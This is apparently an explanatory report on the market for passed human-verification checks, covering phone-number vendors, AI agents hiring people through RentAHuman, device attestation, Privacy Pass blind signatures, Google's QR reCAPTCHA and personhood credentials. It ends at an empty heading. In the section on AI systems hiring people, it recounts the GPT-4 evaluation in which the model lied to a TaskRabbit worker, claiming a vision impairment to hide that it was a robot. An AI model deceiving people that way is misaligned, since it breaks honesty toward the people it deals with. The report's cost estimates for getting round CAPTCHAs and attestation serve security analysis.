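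Quality varies as much as price. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If both vendors charged the average US price for every attempt, a working verification would cost $1.24 from the first and at most $0.29 from the second.

Anton Dek, the paper's lead author, attributes much of the gap to the kind of number. Virtual numbers, which companies rent in bulk for business use, are cheap, but many platforms now recognise and refuse them. Numbers on physical SIM cards from ordinary phone companies look like any customer's, but a vendor needs large banks of phones to offer many of them.

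A buyer usually pays for a phone check once and can spread that cost over everything the account does before the platform closes it. A platform could make the cost recur by asking for a new code later. The buyer would then have to rent the same number again, if the vendor still had it. Honest users who had changed their numbers would also have trouble passing the new check.

### AI systems that hire people

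An AI system can buy a passed test just as any other customer can. The best-known example comes from a 2023 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4 by ARC Evals, a group that studied whether AI models could operate independently. The group's own account, *The TaskRabbit example*, describes how much help the model had.

The prompt told the model that it could not process images and that its task was to hire someone to open an account with the solving service 2Captcha. It also included a false name, a debit card and a login for TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its typed commands and described each page in text.

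The model offered $20, and a worker opened the account within minutes. When the model tried to log in, it got another CAPTCHA and planned to delegate it to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot and entered the worker's answer, but the site showed a second CAPTCHA.

The worker then asked, half jokingly, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned in writing that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second CAPTCHA, but the challenge had expired by the time the model returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the test.

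In the GPT-4 test, hiring a worker to solve a CAPTCHA cost $28.64 before the tip, whereas a solving service charges a fraction of a cent and usually answers within a minute. Because GPT-4 needed a hint and never logged in, the test is weak evidence that it could get past CAPTCHAs on its own. It is better evidence that a worker will help a stranger who gives a plausible reason.

RentAHuman, a marketplace designed for AI agents, has operated since February 2026. People and software can post paid tasks there, and its homepage advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, though many of those people may never have done a task on the site.

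*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Most were harmless or odd, but some asked workers to supply a proof the customer could not or did not want to earn. The table gives the main examples.

| Request | Pay offered | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Open Gmail and Google Voice accounts | $12–15 each, for up to 100 workers | 87 |
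| Open a verified account on a financial platform | $150 | 35 |
| Help with one-time login codes | $60 | 79 |
| Stand in for someone at job interviews and daily meetings | $60 an hour | 72 for a related listing |
| Register with cryptocurrency or financial platforms, including identity checks | $3–5 in cryptocurrency | Not reported |

These listings show what requesters offered to pay, not completed sales. The paper gives two counts of filled places, but by either count requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places advertised. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing required and submitted a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. The applications do show that many people were interested.

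It is also hard to tell how many of the customers were AI agents. Software posted 99 of the 303 listings (32.7%), using an access key or the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other programs. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation. But a person can write a script that posts listings, and the site labelled 300 of the 303 customers as human, including every one that posted through software.

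A later count found a similar mixture. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 779 task listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 30.9% asked for evidence of the worker's identity, and 24.4% required the worker to use an account on another service, for example by posting from it. The site's labels described the customer as an agent or a bot in only 72 listings, from 20 display names.

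Those percentages overstate the trade in proofs. Customers often ask for identity evidence to check that the right worker did the job, and YeckehZaare's categories do not separate this from tasks in which the customer wants the identity itself. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the listings. Two rival marketplaces had one listing between them in May and four in August.

An AI agent that only needs a CAPTCHA solved has little reason to hire someone through a general marketplace, because solving services are faster and cost thousands of times less. A general marketplace becomes useful when the check requires something that solving services don't sell, such as a person who will appear at an interview or put their name on a bank account.

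### Binding a proof to one session

A passed test can't be sold if its holder can't transfer the proof. *ThermoCAPTCHA*, the March 2026 proposal, tries to prevent such transfers. The visitor's thermal camera takes one picture, and a small image-recognition model decides whether it shows a living person. The server then issues a token containing a session identifier, a description of the visitor's device and an expiry time. When the site submits the token, the server rejects it unless the session and device match its records.

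In the prototype's tests, the model correctly recognised 116 of 120 thermal images of people. The researchers then imitated a solving service by obtaining 1,600 valid tokens on one device and trying to use each from another, and the server rejected them all. By contrast, every reCAPTCHA v2 token in the study by Ousat and colleagues was accepted.

The experiment tested only the simplest kind of transfer, in which the attacker doesn't try to look like the worker. Nguyen and colleagues found that solving services already exchange session details with their customers so that the worker and the bot look more like a single visitor. A device description helps only if other devices can't copy it. The experiment did not test whether they can, nor did it test an attacker who hires someone to sit at the attacker's own computer.

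Each thermal image also carries a digital signature, which shows that nobody altered the image after the visitor's computer signed it. But the visitor holds the key and could use it to sign a fake image, so the signature doesn't prove that a real camera took the picture.

A more immediate problem is that most people don't have a thermal camera, and the cheapest ones for phones cost about $38. Visitors without one get an ordinary CAPTCHA instead. An attacker can also visit without a camera, and each pass then costs only as much as solving the ordinary CAPTCHA. Image puzzles with an audio version have the same weakness.

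The system did make the test easier for honest visitors who had a camera. Participants with impaired vision who were not wearing glasses passed 95% of the time and took 7.4 seconds on average, compared with 48% and 20 seconds for reCAPTCHA. Some people who now depend on a friend's help could pass on their own.

A stronger form of binding uses a secret key that the device's hardware never releases, so copying a description of the device is useless. The owner can still sell access by renting out the whole device, operating it on a customer's behalf or letting an agent use it. This takes more work for each customer, which raises the price.

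### When suppliers are scarce

Phone verification shows that a transferable proof can still be expensive. A verification costs about 49 times as much in Japan as in the UK, although the buyer receives a short code in both countries. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. Both make it expensive for vendors to acquire thousands of numbers.

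Higher demand can also push prices up. The researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because political campaigns were buying accounts.

A shortage of phone numbers in one country protects a platform only if attackers need numbers from that country. WhatsApp and Telegram show a user's phone number, so an account posing as a local voter needs a local number. Facebook and Instagram hide the number, and the researchers found no link between elections and prices there. An account opened with a Russian number can comment on a US election without most readers noticing. Attackers can therefore buy numbers from the cheapest country the platform accepts. A platform could refuse numbers from cheap countries, but it would also turn away honest people who live there.

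SIM cards are only moderately scarce because a vendor can use one card for hundreds of platforms and recover its cost from the popular ones. People are scarcer. If a platform could limit each person to one account for life, each seller would have only one to sell, and an attacker would need a new seller for every account. The offer of $12–15 for new Gmail accounts, which had up to 100 places and attracted 87 applications, gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to recruit them.

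Making proofs that someone is human scarce affects their price but doesn't prevent their sale. People have sold accounts linked to scans of their own irises. Someone who rarely uses their proof, or who needs money urgently, may sell it for much less than it is worth to the buyer.

### Penalties for sellers

Laws can raise a supplier's price by adding risk, and for CAPTCHA workers a small risk would be enough. If a worker earns 0.05 cents per solve and each solve carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $500 fine, the expected fine equals the worker's pay. But the attacker, the solving service, the worker and the website are often in four different countries, and no one has much reason to pursue somebody who earns less than $3 a day.

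Phone vendors are larger and easier to identify. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, which are collections of SIM cards that vendors use to send or receive messages in bulk. The University of Cambridge published its price data before the law took effect, so the data do not show whether the law works.

After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, but vendors based in Russia continued to sell numbers from other countries. The ban cut off a supply that was among the cheapest, at an average of 8 cents, but buyers who did not need a Russian number could switch to British ones for about 2 cents more.

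Penalties should work better against people who lend accounts in their own names, because the site can identify them and close their accounts without going to court. An account may have taken years to build, so even a small chance of losing it raises the price the owner charges.

This deters only people who understand what they are selling. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see a description of the task but not its purpose. Someone who opens an account for $12 may think of it as data entry, and will not ask for extra money to cover a risk they don't know about.

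## Device attestation and hardware tokens

A site can make a proof harder to sell by tying it to hardware. Device attestation does this with a signed statement, rooted in the device's hardware, that the device is genuine and unmodified. An attacker who needs a signature from another phone has to buy, rent or borrow one. Many devices can produce the statement in the background, so honest visitors with such devices lose almost no time.

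### How attestation works

Suppose a bank wants to know that a login comes from a genuine phone running the maker's software:

1. The maker builds a secure chip, or a walled-off part of the main processor, into each phone. It holds a private key that the phone's other software can use but not read.
2. The maker signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to one of its phones.
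3. When the customer logs in, the bank's server sends the phone a random number. An attacker can't reuse an old answer, because it would contain the wrong number.
4. The secure hardware signs a statement containing the random number and a description of the phone, such as its model, its software version and whether anyone has replaced the operating system.
5. The server checks the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the maker's published key. It then decides whether to accept a phone of that description.

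App developers can leave most of this to the platform owner. On Android, Google's Play Integrity service examines the phone and returns a verdict. It replaced SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). Apple's equivalent for iPhone apps is App Attest.

The result is only as reliable as the hardware and the list of accepted devices. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android that Google does not approve, described the weaknesses in a May 2026 statement, *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*. According to the statement, attackers can fake Play Integrity's ordinary verdict in software, although Google is good at noticing when they do it at scale. To fake the strictest verdict, they need keys leaked from a phone's secure hardware. GrapheneOS's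 *Attestation compatibility guide* adds that some low-quality phones shipped with broken hardware attestation and still pass Play Integrity.

Even when attestation works, the bank learns only that the secure hardware in an accepted phone just signed the bank's random number. It doesn't learn whether anyone is holding the phone, or whether its owner has 200 others next to it.

Attestation also creates a privacy problem. If each phone signs with its own key, every site that checks the signature can recognise the phone, and the owner can't delete the key as they would a cookie.

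### Tokens that sites cannot trace

Privacy Pass addresses this by separating the company that examines the device from the site that relies on the result. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describe four parties: the visitor's device, the site, an attester that examines the device, and an issuer that signs tokens for devices the attester has approved. When someone opens a ticket seller's page:

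1. The site asks the browser for a token and names an issuer that it trusts.
2. The device proves itself to an attester that the issuer trusts. The proof may be a hardware attestation, but it can also be a solved CAPTCHA.
3. The device sends the issuer a token request, usually through the attester, and the issuer signs it.
4. The browser gives the finished token to the site, which checks the issuer's signature and makes sure that nobody has spent the token before.

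Privacy Pass was first used to limit abusive traffic from services such as the anonymity network Tor while letting their honest users through.

A blind signature keeps the issuer from recognising its own token later. The issuer signs the token without seeing it, as if signing a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The cryptographer David Chaum invented the technique to make digital payments untraceable. *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) specifies the version below.

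The issuer has a public key, made up of the numbers n and e, and a private key d. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, and keeping the remainder after division by n each time, gives back the original number. "Mod n" means that remainder. The device chooses a random token m and a random blinding number r, which it never reveals. Then:

- The device blinds the token: z = m × rᵉ mod n
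- The issuer signs the blinded token: t = zᵈ mod n
- The device removes the blinding: s = t × r⁻¹ mod n
- The site checks the signature: sᵉ mod n = m

The third step works because zᵈ = mᵈ × rᵉᵈ = mᵈ × r (mod n). Multiplying by r⁻¹ cancels r and leaves mᵈ, the issuer's ordinary signature on m, which the issuer produced without seeing m.

The example calculation uses a toy key with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a token m = 5 and a blinding number r = 2.

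| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Device | 5 × 2³ = 40; 40 mod 33 | z = 7 |
| Sign | Issuer | 7⁷ = 823,543; 823,543 mod 33 | t = 28 |
| Unblind | Device | 2 × 17 = 34, so r⁻¹ = 17; 28 × 17 = 476; 476 mod 33 | s = 14 |
| Check | Site | 14³ = 2,744; 2,744 mod 33 | 5, which equals m |

The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the site saw 5 and 14. Even if they share these numbers, they can't use them to link the two events. The issuer's 7 could equally have come from a token of 10 blinded with 16, since 10 × 16³ also leaves 7. Each of the 20 tokens that this toy key can sign has exactly one blinding number that gives 7, so the issuer can't rule out any of them.

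Anyone could factor 33 and work out the private key, so real keys have hundreds of digits. Real devices also hash and pad the token before blinding it. Denis and colleagues cite a proof that, under a standard assumption about RSA, an attacker can't produce more valid tokens than the number of signatures they obtain. An issuer can therefore control the supply of tokens by counting its signatures, without knowing where anyone uses the tokens.

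Apple brought Privacy Pass to ordinary browsing in 2022 under the name Private Access Tokens, starting with iOS 16 and macOS Ventura. Apple is the attester, and its server checks the device's hardware certificate and whether the owner's Apple account is in good standing. Outside companies, at first Cloudflare and Fastly, issue the tokens. Cloudflare's Turnstile uses these tokens when it asks Apple to vouch for a visitor's hardware.

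A site that accepts an issuer's tokens also accepts every attester the issuer trusts, and the token doesn't show which one examined the visitor. An attacker therefore only has to pay for the cheapest attester. If an issuer gave out 30 tokens per solved CAPTCHA and solves cost $2 per thousand, an attacker would pay about 7 cents for a thousand tokens, however strict the issuer's other attesters were.

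Unlinkability also protects abusers. A site can refuse a visitor who misbehaves, but neither the site nor the issuer knows which device the visitor used, so the issuer can't stop giving that device tokens.

### Security keys and the drinking bird

In May 2021, Cloudflare tried a simpler kind of hardware proof, which it called "Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood". Instead of solving a CAPTCHA, visitors could touch a security key, a small device, usually shaped like a USB stick, that people touch to confirm a login. The key signed a random number, and Cloudflare checked that the key came from a manufacturer it trusted, at first Yubico and two smaller brands. Cloudflare said this took about five seconds, compared with its estimate of 32 seconds for a CAPTCHA.

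Manufacturers protect the privacy of security key owners by putting the same attestation key into a batch of at least 100,000 devices. Cloudflare could see which batch a visitor's security key belonged to but could not identify the individual device.

Yuriy Ackermann, a consultant who specialises in this login technology, objected that attestation identifies a model of device and proves nothing about a person. Cloudflare had raised a form of this objection in its announcement, where it described a drinking bird, the toy that keeps dipping its beak into a glass, set up to tap the key's touch sensor all day. It replied that the bird would produce proofs more slowly than a professional solving service.

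That answer is fair for one machine pressing one key, but an attacker can buy several keys. A $20 key that produces a proof every five seconds makes 17,280 a day and 6.3 million a year. Over that year, the key costs about a third of a cent per thousand proofs, roughly a thirtieth of the cheapest solving service's list price in July 2026. Devices in the same batch share an attestation key to protect their owners' privacy, so Cloudflare can't use the attestation to tell that one device has produced thousands of proofs.

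### What a rack of phones costs

A phone's secure hardware can give a much more expensive proof than Cloudflare's security keys did, provided somebody counts how often each phone passes. The attacker in this case buys phones, puts them in a rack and has software or a mechanical finger press whatever button the check requires:

cost per thousand passes = 1,000 × price of a phone ÷ (days in use × passes per day)

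A $50 phone that passes 100 attestation checks a day for a year provides 36,500 passes, at $1.37 per thousand. A limit of ten passes a day would raise the cost to $13.70 per thousand.

| Passes per phone per day | Passes in a year | Cost per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 17,280 (one every five seconds) | 6.3 million | $0.008 |
| 1,000 | 365,000 | $0.14 |
| 100 | 36,500 | $1.37 |
| 10 | 3,650 | $13.70 |
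| 1 | 365 | $137.00 |

The phone costs $50 in every row, so the quota determines the cost per pass. Without a quota, attestation is cheaper to pass than a CAPTCHA. A phone check costs the attacker more than a solving service that charges $2 per thousand only if the limit is 68 passes a day or fewer. An account thief whose attempts are worth 2.5 cents each would still profit at ten passes a day and would start to lose money only at five, when a thousand passes cost $27.40.

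The attacker also pays for power and labour. A phone that draws 3 watts around the clock uses about 26 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $4 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That adds about 11 cents per thousand passes if the phone makes 100 passes a day, or $1.08 if it makes ten. Someone has to set up the rack and replace phones that fail or get blocked. The attacker can recover some of the cost by selling the phones afterwards.

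The limit has to apply to a phone's passes across all sites. If each site counts separately and allows ten a day, a rack that works on 100 sites gets 1,000 passes a day from each phone, and the price falls to 14 cents per thousand. A single site can't count a phone's passes on other sites, and it can't recognise a returning phone that uses unlinkable tokens. The attester can count them because it examines the phone each time, and it doesn't need to know which sites the tokens are for. Apple told developers in 2022 that its attester could limit how many tokens a device gets, partly to catch device farms. Some newer credentials have a built-in quota, so no one has to trust the attester to count.

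Because the proof is still transferable, an attacker may also be able to rent passes from phone owners who use only a few of their daily allowance. If an owner rented out ten passes a day for 50 cents a month, a thousand passes could cost as little as $1.67, an eighth of the price from a rack. The real price would probably be higher, because an attacker would need thousands of willing owners, who would risk having the attester block their phones.

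The price of the cheapest phone that passes matters as much as the quota. The GrapheneOS project says that Play Integrity accepts phones that have had no security updates for ten years, so old second-hand phones are suitable for a rack. If Google refused phones worth less than $200, every price in the table would quadruple, but honest people with cheaper phones would also have to spend four times as much on a phone that passes.

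### What each party learns

With direct attestation, the site or its provider sees a signed description of the phone and possibly a key that identifies it. Privacy Pass divides this information between the parties.

| Party | What it learns | What the design hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence about the device, its internet address and the time | Which site the visitor is on |
| Issuer | The blinded request, the time and sometimes the site's name | The finished token |
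| Site | The visitor's internet address, the time and that the token is valid | Which attester examined the device, and what it found |

If the three collude, they share everything in the middle column. The blind signature still prevents them from matching a token to its issue directly, but times and internet addresses might let them do so. If an issuer signs ten requests a second, and a site receives a token a second after the visitor's device got its signature, the visitor is hidden among only ten or so devices, and a matching internet address would identify which one. Davidson and colleagues therefore say that some arrangements need an anonymising service, such as Tor, to hide the address. In their model, the visitor has to trust the attester but can treat the issuer and the site as hostile.

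Sites have to trade some of this privacy against security. If they accept tokens that a device collected earlier, the time a token was issued is little help in linking it to a visit, but an attacker can stockpile tokens and use them when a ticket sale opens. If they require a token made for the current visit, attackers can't stockpile them, but each token is issued and used at nearly the same time, which makes the two events easier to link.

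A dishonest issuer could also create a separate signing key for one person. Any token that verified with that key would identify them despite the blinding. Visitors are safe from this only if they can check that everyone receives the same public key.

### Web Environment Integrity

Apple's tokens work in Apple's browser and devices. In 2023 Google engineers proposed a general version for the web, called Web Environment Integrity. It would have let a site ask for a statement about the browser's software environment, signed by an attester such as the maker of the operating system. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, fake engagement and cheating in games. They said they were only giving websites what apps could already do, according to *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, an article for the digital rights group EFF (Doctorow, 2026).

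Critics said attestation would take control of the browser away from its user. Anyone can now write a browser by following the published standards, and its user decides what it displays. With attestation, a site could refuse any browser that an approved company had not certified. Doctorow argues that sites would use this against people who block advertisements, trackers or autoplaying videos. Some of the browser modifications that do this blocking also make pages usable for people with photosensitive epilepsy or poor contrast vision.

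The draft discussed a safeguard in which browsers would withhold the statement on a random share of visits. A site that turned away every visitor without a statement would then lose real customers. The safeguard would also have weakened the defence, because a bot without a statement would look like one of those customers. A site could have used the statements to estimate how much of its traffic was fake, but not to block each bot.

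Google withdrew the proposal in November 2023 after strong public opposition, including from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Google said it would instead work on a narrower version for web pages displayed inside Android apps.

### What Google's 2026 check requires

Google's new QR code challenge revived the dispute. In May 2026, Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reported that phones without Google's software would fail the check by default. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an archived help page from October 2025 that already listed Google Play services, Google's proprietary background software for Android phones, as a requirement.

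According to Google Cloud's documentation, the site shows a QR code, which the visitor scans with a phone. The phone then carries out the verification in its trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the processor. On Android, the visitor also presses "Confirm verification". Visitors already browsing on a phone press a button instead of scanning a code. The challenge reached Preview, Google's term for features still on trial, on 24 July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*.

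The table combines that documentation with Google's help page for visitors.

| Visitor's device | Can it complete the QR code challenge? |
|---|---|
| Android phone with Google Play services 25.41.30 or later | Yes |
| Android phone without Google Play services | No |
| iPhone or iPad with iOS 16.4 or later | Yes |
| iPhone or iPad with iOS 15.0 up to 16.4 | Yes, after installing Google's reCAPTCHA app |
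| iPhone or iPad with an older system | No |
| Computer with no phone to hand | No |

The two Google pages differ slightly, since the documentation requires iOS 16. Neither mentions Play Integrity or a requirement that an Android phone be Google-certified. GrapheneOS said in May that the check worked on its system for users who install Google Play services in a sandbox, where it runs without special privileges. So Google says that an Android phone needs its software, but it has not documented a requirement for an approved device. Critics expect such a requirement to follow, because the check already uses secure hardware, and GrapheneOS says that Google is gradually making hardware attestation part of Play Integrity's ordinary verdict.

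Visitors who can't complete the challenge can switch to a picture or audio puzzle. Google's help page stated this by July 2026, while a copy from March listed only the device requirements. The alternatives address the complaint about access for now, but attackers can switch to them too, which removes most of the security.

Zhen said when announcing the challenge that it was meant to make automated fraud "economically unviable". That could only happen on sites that no longer offer alternatives, and even there it would depend on a limit on how many verifications one phone may complete. Google's documentation gives no such limit. It also describes no check that the phone and the computer are in the same place, so a solving service might be able to show the code to a worker with a phone somewhere else. If the scan took as long as an image puzzle, the worker's time would cost the same as it does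 now.

Unlike Web Environment Integrity, the challenge examines the phone and not the browser that shows the code. This favours users because it gives the site no obvious way to detect an ad blocker on a desktop computer. It also means the challenge can't show that a person controls the desktop browser. An AI agent could fill in the order form and ask its owner to scan the code, which is reasonable if the owner is honest and has one agent.

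Google has said less about what it collects. Friendly Captcha's *Google Cloud Fraud Defense* notes that the public documentation doesn't fully explain which signals come from the phone, how long Google keeps them, or whether they could identify one person across many sites. Friendly Captcha sells a competing product, but the questions are fair. Using a blind signature would resolve the last question, but Google's documentation of the QR code challenge doesn't mention blind signatures.

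### Who is shut out

If sites stopped offering alternatives, they would shut out people who have no smartphone, have an old one, or have removed Google's software from theirs. GrapheneOS expects users of Windows, desktop Linux and other systems to need a phone from Apple or one certified by Google. Buying a $50 phone for this purpose would be a minor expense for an attacker but a significant one for an individual. Over a year, a person who met the check five times a week would pay about 19 cents a pass, 140 times as much as for a phone in an attacker's rack that passes 100 times a day.

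Per-device quotas are a problem for people who share devices. If a library computer with hardware attestation were limited to ten passes a day and 40 people each needed one, 30 of them would get none. Families who share a tablet would reach the limit less often. A higher limit for public computers would help, but it would give attackers a reason to get their own devices classed as public computers.

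Companies that rely on a platform owner's verdict about a device can exclude some users, as has happened with mobile payments. Keverenge (2026) reported in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* that Google's security checks prevent GrapheneOS users from paying by phone through Google Wallet. Users in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America have other apps that work, but there are few in North America, where about 35% of GrapheneOS users live. Because far fewer people use GrapheneOS than ordinary Android, a shop loses little business by turning them away and is unlikely to change its policy when they complain.

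The same outcome would matter more on the web because reCAPTCHA is so widely used. Google automatically moved all existing reCAPTCHA customers to its new platform, which it says protects more than 14 million domains. Those sites don't have to use the QR code challenge. But if Google later made it the default, or refused phones it had not certified, the rule could reach a large part of the web without any standards body having discussed it.

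GrapheneOS calls the system anti-competitive. To get certified, a phone maker has to license Google's package of apps, including Chrome, and a company that refuses can't pass Play Integrity however secure its phones are. GrapheneOS has an interest in saying so, since it competes with certified Android, and its claim to be far more secure than anything Google approves is its own assessment. But it also points out that phones that have gone ten years without an update can pass, which is hard to defend on security grounds. If Google only wanted to keep out insecure phones, it would presumably have refused those first.

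Doctorow objects to remote attestation itself because he believes a device should not disclose information its owner wants to keep private. GrapheneOS agrees that services shouldn't ban people for their choice of hardware or operating system, but adds that companies that insist on attestation could at least use Android's own hardware attestation instead of Google's verdict. Both rely on the same secure hardware, but with Android's attestation each company decides which operating systems to accept, so a bank could accept GrapheneOS.

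If each service kept its own list of approved operating systems, Google would have less power over banks, which have security teams to maintain one. A small forum has nobody to do this and would probably use its CAPTCHA provider's list. Some European companies are developing an alternative called Unified Attestation, which would let a group of firms, rather than Google, decide which systems to approve. GrapheneOS opposes it because people using systems the group had not approved would still be locked out.

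## Credentials that prove a unique person

A personhood credential is a digital credential showing that its holder is a real person who holds only one from that issuer. If a ticket seller accepts one issuer and allows one account per credential, a broker who wants 49 accounts needs 49 people's credentials. If the seller limited accounts by device attestation instead, the broker could get more accounts by buying more phones.

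### The two requirements

The usual starting point is the design in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 32 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and various technology groups. They argued that AI can imitate a person online but cannot appear in person or break modern cryptography, so they proposed a credential that requires an offline step to obtain and cryptography to use.

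It has to meet two requirements:

- **Credential limit.** The issuer gives each person at most one credential, and checks for earlier ones when somebody enrols. Since people can lose or sell a credential, it must also expire, or the issuer must check from time to time that the original holder still has it.
- **Unlinkable pseudonyms.** The holder appears to each site under a different pseudonym. A site can recognise a returning holder, but it can't tell that another site has the same visitor. The issuer can't trace where anyone uses a credential, even if it pools its records with the sites.

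A personhood credential, unlike an unlinkable device token, gives one person the same pseudonym on every visit to a site, so a ban can last.

Adler and colleagues preferred several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, because a single issuer could dictate terms and shut people out. A site that accepts three issuers therefore lets one person open three accounts. They considered this acceptable because three accounts per person do far less damage than a hundred.

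### Proving membership without giving a name

In the simplest version, the issuer publishes a list of public keys, one for each person enrolled, and each person's phone holds the matching private key. Alice uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince a site that she holds a private key matching some key on the list, without revealing anything else. If she signed a message with her key instead, the site would learn which public key was hers, and every other site could recognise it.

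Suppose the list has only two people, Alice and Ben. Each person's public key is the remainder when 2 raised to the power of their private key is divided by 23. Alice's private key is 3, so her public key is 8. Ben's public key is 13, and Alice doesn't know his private key.

1. Alice fakes a proof for Ben's key by working backwards. She picks a challenge, 4, and an answer, 5, and calculates the opening number that makes them fit, which is 12. For her own key she picks a random number, 6, and calculates 2⁶ mod 23 = 18. She sends the site both opening numbers.
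2. The site replies with a random challenge, 9.
3. Alice has to divide the 9 between the two keys. She has already used 4 on Ben's, which leaves 5 for hers. Her answer is 6 + 5 × 3 = 21, which she reduces to 10 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic.
4. The site checks that the two challenges add up to 9 and that both rows below balance.

| Public key | Opening number | Challenge | Answer | The site's check (mod 23) |
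|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Alice) | 18 | 5 | 10 | 2¹⁰ and 18 × 8⁵ both leave 12 |
| 13 (Ben) | 12 | 4 | 5 | 2⁵ and 12 × 13⁴ both leave 9 |

Both rows balance, so the site can't tell which one Alice faked. She could fake only one because the site chose the total after she had sent her opening numbers. Someone with neither private key would have had to guess the total of 9 in advance, with a one-in-eleven chance here and a negligible chance with numbers of realistic size.

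This proof gets longer with every name on the list. Working systems would use other methods, some of which keep the proof short even for millions of people.

The pseudonym, which cryptographers call a nullifier, comes from a second calculation that combines the private key with a number that stands for the site. If a forum's number is 3, Alice calculates 3³ = 27, which leaves 4 as her nullifier there. If a ticket seller's number is 4, she calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. A full system also makes her prove that the same private key produced both the nullifier and the key on the list. The forum stores the 4 and refuses a second account to anyone who presents it again. The ticket seller sees only 18, and with realistic numbers nobody can connect the two without Alice's private key.

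The theory of how to combine the older components of these credentials is still new. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) described *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* as the start of a rigorous foundation for it.

### Scanning irises

The cryptography ensures that each entry on the issuer's list gets one pseudonym per site, but whether each person has only one entry depends on how the issuer enrols people.

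World, formerly Worldcoin, enrols people with a device called the Orb, which photographs their face and irises, converts the iris images into a code and checks that nobody with that code has enrolled before. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded World, and a company called Tools for Humanity develops it. Adler and two co-authors also worked at OpenAI, but the group said it endorsed no particular system.

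World had enrolled 1.7 million people by May 2023 and 6 million by July 2024. By April 2026 it had enrolled nearly 18 million, under 2% of its original goal of a billion, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). Value the Markets' *World Foundation Closes $65 Million in WLD Token Sales Through OTC Transactions* reports 948 active Orbs, roughly one for every nine million people. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but people must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Living too far from an Orb probably excludes more people than any characteristic of their eyes.

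Adler and colleagues gave no error rate for iris matching, though they warned that biometric accuracy can vary between demographic groups. The rate matters more as the system grows, because the Orb has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in a billion comparisons, it would turn away 1.8% of honest newcomers with 18 million people enrolled, and 63% with a billion enrolled. At one false match in a trillion, it would turn away 0.1% with a billion enrolled. World could require a closer match before rejecting someone, which would admit more honest newcomers but also let more people enrol twice.

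### Government documents and the EU wallet

An issuer can also rely on a document that the state already limits to one per person. The issuer records that somebody has used a tax or passport number, so nobody can use it again, but doesn't record which credential that person received. Passports with chips suit this well because the chip holds data that the issuing state has signed. Many American identity cards have no such chip, and applicants prove they hold a card by sending a photo or video, which AI can fake.

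About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to an estimate Adler and colleagues cite, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use for online transactions. Refugees are especially likely to be among them.

The European Union's digital identity wallet would be the largest base for such credentials in Europe. It is an optional phone app for storing official documents such as identity cards and driving licences, and every member state was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that three of the 27 offered one. On 2 December a Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still writing the certification requirements, which may be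 why the official did not count the three early wallets.

A wallet is not yet a personhood credential because its main purpose is to let people identify themselves, and a site that learns a visitor's name learns much more than it needs to. In Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026), digital rights groups also warn that the safeguards are not ready and the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

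Document checks can fail to detect an invented person. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Web fraud enters a new age* that criminals sell complete synthetic identities for as little as $200, and that these can pass the identity checks financial firms run. An issuer that relied on the same remote checks would give a credential to each invented person who passed.

### Vouching

In the third method, existing members vouch for newcomers, starting from a few people whom everybody trusts, so it requires no scanner or government. Some groups find those first members at "pseudonym parties", where many venues close their doors at the same moment and give each person inside one credential, so nobody can collect a second at another venue.

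In *Who Watches the Watchmen*, a review of systems for proving that someone is a unique person, Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) argued that identity systems built only on claims signed by outside authorities create no new source of legitimacy. Vouching might create one, because the community itself decides who belongs.

Friends can confirm that a person exists much more easily than they can confirm that the person hasn't enrolled elsewhere. Someone with separate circles of friends at work and at church could get a credential through each. People with few connections may get none. Vouching systems have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, a broadly similar blockchain project, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

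### What a verified person costs

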